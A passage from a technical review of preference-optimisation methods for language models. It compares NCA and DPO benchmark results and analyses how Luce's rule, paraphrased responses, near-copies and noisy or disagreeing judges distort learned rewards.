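|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
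| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| LeetCode (coding) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| Average of eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the larger model, NCA finished 7.8 points above DPO but only 1.6 above the starting point, so most of its lead came from DPO's decline. On the smaller model, NCA gained 11.2 points, but its HumanEval score fell, and nearly all of its lead over DPO came from three sets of school-level word problems (GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv).

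The smaller model may also have gained simply from training on UltraInteract's preferred solutions for the first time. The larger model had already trained on them before the comparison. Raising the likelihood of those solutions could have taught the smaller model much of what ordinary fine-tuning would have. The comparison has no baseline fine-tuned on the same solutions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from this effect.

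Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning, where the preferred response is often the correct answer, and say DPO may suit general instructions better. But in their human evaluation on general instructions, NCA beat standard DPO 59.4% of the time, the highest rate of any method they tested. They also found NCA less sensitive to α and β, whereas DPO sometimes collapsed. SPACE, a later method that uses the binary form, did better than SPIN, but the two also used different values of β, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of absolute scores either.

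### The price of an absolute level

The binary form has to fit the normalising constant correctly for every prompt, and its probabilities can be wrong when it can't. Ma and Collins give an example with two prompts and two responses, here called y and y′. The model has one parameter for the strength of y after prompt 1 and another shared by the other three prompt-response pairs. The true strengths are 1 and 3, respectively, so y follows prompt 1 a quarter of the time, and the two responses are equally likely after prompt 2. The negatives are sampled uniformly.

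The binary form estimates the ratio of each prompt-response combination's frequency in the data to its frequency among the negatives. For y after prompt 1, this ratio is 1/4 to 1/2, or 0.5. For the other three combinations, the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 1. One parameter has to represent all three, so it settles at their average, 7/6. The estimated odds of y against y′ after prompt 1 are then 0.5 to 7/6, or 3/7, but the true odds are 1/3. More negatives don't correct this error. The ranking form avoids it by comparing responses only within a prompt.

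Giving each prompt its own constant makes the binary form consistent again, but estimating the constants takes data. In a simulation with 16,000 examples and 32 negatives each, Ma and Collins raised the number of contexts from 100 to 400. The binary form's error with separate constants grew with the number of contexts, while the ranking form's error did not. Without the constants, the binary form did much worse, with a KL divergence from the true distribution of 0.19 for 100 contexts and 0.26 for 400.

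The problem does not arise for a language model at β = 1, because the constant is then always 1. NCA's ideal rewards require the constant to equal 1 at any β. But when β is below 1, the constant is less than 1 for every policy except the reference, so no other policy can produce those rewards.

In the three-response example, the reference policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the target is uniform. At β = 0.5, the softmax loss leads to a policy of (0.11, 0.22, 0.67), and Chen and colleagues' theory predicts the same policy for NCA. Minimising the NCA loss over actual policies instead gives about (0.17, 0.30, 0.53), because the NCA theorem assumes unlimited model capacity, which this way of computing the reward doesn't provide. The error here keeps the policy closer to the reference, which may be harmless or even useful.

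### Paraphrases and Luce's rule

Luce's assumption that the odds between two responses don't depend on the other options is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) shows that it fails when one response paraphrases another. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet and have equal rewards, Luce's rule gives each a probability of 1/3. But "feline" only paraphrases "cat", so "dog" should keep the probability of 1/2 it had against "cat" alone.

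Such errors can reverse the order of rewards. In another of their examples, 60% of judges like one kind of response and 40% like another. Each judge sees two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, and chooses at random between responses of the kind they like. Each popular response is chosen 30% of the time and the other response 40%, so the softmax loss gives the highest reward to the response that the minority likes.

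Splitting the choices into pairs doesn't help, because a win for the minority's response counts as two victories over the popular kind, while a win for a popular response counts as one victory over the minority's kind. Asking judges for a full ranking does help if they order equivalent responses at random. The table shows what each procedure learns when the reward model gives one score to each kind. The correct odds are 3 to 2.

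| Judgement | Loss | Learned odds, popular kind to other kind |
|---|---|---|
| One response of each kind | Pairwise | 3 : 2 |
| Best of three | Softmax | 3 : 4 |
| Best of three | Split into pairs | 3 : 4 |
| Full ranking of three | Split into pairs | 3 : 2 |
| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 2 : 1 |

So the InstructGPT method of splitting full rankings has an advantage that the usual comparison of statistical efficiency misses.

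Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data, the reversed reward leads to a policy that almost never produces the popular kind. This happens if the share of judges who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the responses in sets that contain both kinds. Suppose 80% of the samples are of the popular kind. With one rejected response, any majority of judges is enough to prevent the failure. The majority has to exceed 66% with three rejected responses and 76% with seven. Adding rejected responses makes the failure more likely, and so does improving the model that generates them.

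They also tested the effect on a real reward model, built on a small version of PaLM 2. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and was instructed to prefer informative ones 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. After training on 800 choices between one concise and one informative answer, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. After training on 800 choices among one concise and three informative answers, its accuracy fell below 50%.

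The judge chose an informative answer about 70% of the time in both conditions. Under Luce's rule, the rate would have risen to 87.5% when there were three informative answers. The result clearly violates the rule, but the design largely guaranteed this, because the instruction to prefer one type or the other didn't depend on how many answers of each type were available. The experiment shows what happens to a reward model when judges fall into groups that prefer different types of answer, but it isn't evidence of how often human judges do so.

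A related problem affects methods that score a response by its log probability, without first dividing the probability by the reference policy's. If judges prefer one idea to another by 60 to 40, these methods make each wording of the first 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. With 10 wordings of each, the first idea gets 60% of the probability. With 10 wordings of the first and 100 of the second, it gets 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can be phrased in more ways. DPO largely avoids this problem with pairs, because the reference policy already spreads its probability over the wordings.

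### What near-copies do to N

Samples from one language model often resemble one another because the model puts most of its probability on a narrow range of answers, and preference training narrows that range further. For a factual question like the one about Oppenheimer, nearly every sample may give the same answer with more or less detail.

Suppose 90% of samples are paraphrases of one answer and each of ten other answers makes up 1%. A set of eight samples then contains 1.8 different answers on average, and 43% of such sets contain only the common answer. If all eight samples have the same score, the effective N is one, and they act as a single rejected response with log 8, or about 2.1, added to its score, like the copies in Hong and colleagues' comparison.

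Rejected responses that paraphrase the preferred response, y0, cause a different problem. If there are three of them and the reward model scores all four responses alike, the probability of y0 can't exceed 1/4. Training can lower the loss further only by rewarding accidental differences in wording. This may be one reason ReNCE did better when it left other correct solutions out of the denominator.

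Removing near-copies before a judge compares the responses should make the remaining ones fit Luce's rule better. If nobody judges the responses, removing copies changes the learned reward, as does any selection for variety, including the one in MISP-DPO. Repeated answers among unjudged samples add little information but don't violate the Bayes derivation.

### Models for similar responses

Economists usually handle similar options by changing the choice model. The nested logit groups similar options into nests. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes it as a two-stage choice. In the standard form of the model, a nest's strength is [Σ exp(r/λ)]^λ, where the sum runs over its members and λ lies between 0 and 1. The judge first chooses a nest with probability proportional to its strength, then chooses one of its members by a softmax of r/λ.

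With λ = 1, this is Luce's rule. As λ approaches zero, exact copies count as one option, so in the pet example the probability of "dog" rises from 1/3 at λ = 1 to 0.41 at λ = 0.5 and approaches 1/2. The developer has to decide which responses share a nest, perhaps by clustering them. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) points out that the model still assumes independence between members of the same nest and between nests.

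The mixed logit instead averages softmax probabilities over different types of judges. Under mild conditions, it can approximate any model in which judges maximise a random utility, according to *MixDPO* (2026), which applies the mixed logit to DPO. With two types, it would fit the 60–40 example almost exactly. Fitting the model usually requires simulation, because the average rarely has a simple formula.

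Pairs alone may not show that such a model is needed. In the pet example, every pair of words can produce an even split, which Luce's rule fits perfectly. The error appears only when the choice is among all three words. So larger sets can help detect similarity even when the softmax loss handles it badly.

Training on pairs can also go wrong. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained policies on synthetic preferences among options R, B and G. With only R and B available, the policy chose B, which most judges preferred. When G was added, the policy chose R almost every time. This can happen when no single set of rewards fits all the comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with their penalty, the rewards then follow each response's average win rate. Suppose B beats R 60% of the time and G 55% of the time, while R beats G 90% of the time. B averages 57.5% and R averages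 65%, so R gets the higher reward even though B beats it in most direct comparisons.

Adding copies of G gives it even more influence on these averages. To prevent this, Procaccia and colleagues represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. In one example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added close to the third, it takes most of the third's weight, and the two together have 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy barely changes the rewards if judges' rewards vary smoothly across the space.

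They tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which they also used to simulate judges who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under the ordinary loss but hardly changed the weighted rewards. As they acknowledge, one constructed case doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Wrong labels and judges who disagree

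A wrong choice among several responses seems no worse than a wrong pair, judging by the weights, even though it pushes one response above all the others at once. Suppose a good response scores 3, two ordinary ones score 0, and the judge picks an ordinary one by mistake. The softmax pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.95 and the good one down with a weight of 0.91, while a single mistaken pair would have weights of 0.95 for both. The upward push from one softmax can't exceed 1, however large N is. If the developer splits the choice into separate pairs, the mistake counts repeatedly and the upward push here is 1.45.

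Judges have more ways to go wrong when they see more responses, but random mistakes distort the softmax less than they distort pairs because they are spread over more wrong answers. Suppose a judge chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise picks the best response. With pairs, the judge picks the best response 19 times as often as the other one, so the learned reward gap can't exceed log 19, or 2.9. With four responses, the random choices are spread over three wrong answers, and the limit rises to log 37, or 3.6. Adding responses doesn't help if the mistakes always go to the second-best response. If the judge picks that response 10% of the time and the best one otherwise, the gap between them is limited to log 9, or 2.2, for any N.

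A developer who knows the rate of random choices, ε, can include it in the likelihood:

−log[(1 − ε)p_0 + ε/(N+1)],

where p_0 is the softmax probability of the preferred response. This reduces the influence of labels that the model finds very surprising. In the example with the mistaken judge, ε = 0.1 cuts the update to 55% of its former size. It also slows learning from surprising labels that are correct, and it doesn't address near misses.

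Small errors matter most when preferences are nearly certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers three responses, where the first beats the third 99% of the time and the third beats the second 2% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, so it predicts that the first beats the second 67% of the time. If training changes the 99% to 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%, and if it changes the 99% to 99.99%, the prediction rises above 99%. (The paper prints 96% for the last case, but its formula gives 99.5%.) The paper also shows that the Plackett–Luce model can be similarly sensitive. Putting the first two responses in the same set would let a judge compare them directly instead of having the model infer the result.

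Disagreement between judges differs from noise because each judge may be perfectly consistent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two judges and two responses, no algorithm can always recover the judges' average reward from comparisons that don't record who made them. Suppose one judge rates the first response 10 points higher than the second, and the other judge rates it 10 points lower. The average gap is zero, and each response wins half the time. If the first judge's gap grows to 100 points, the average becomes 45, but the win rate is still almost exactly half. Recording who made each choice would reveal the disagreement but not how strongly the first judge feels, because a judge with a 10-point gap already makes the same choice more than 99.99% of the time.
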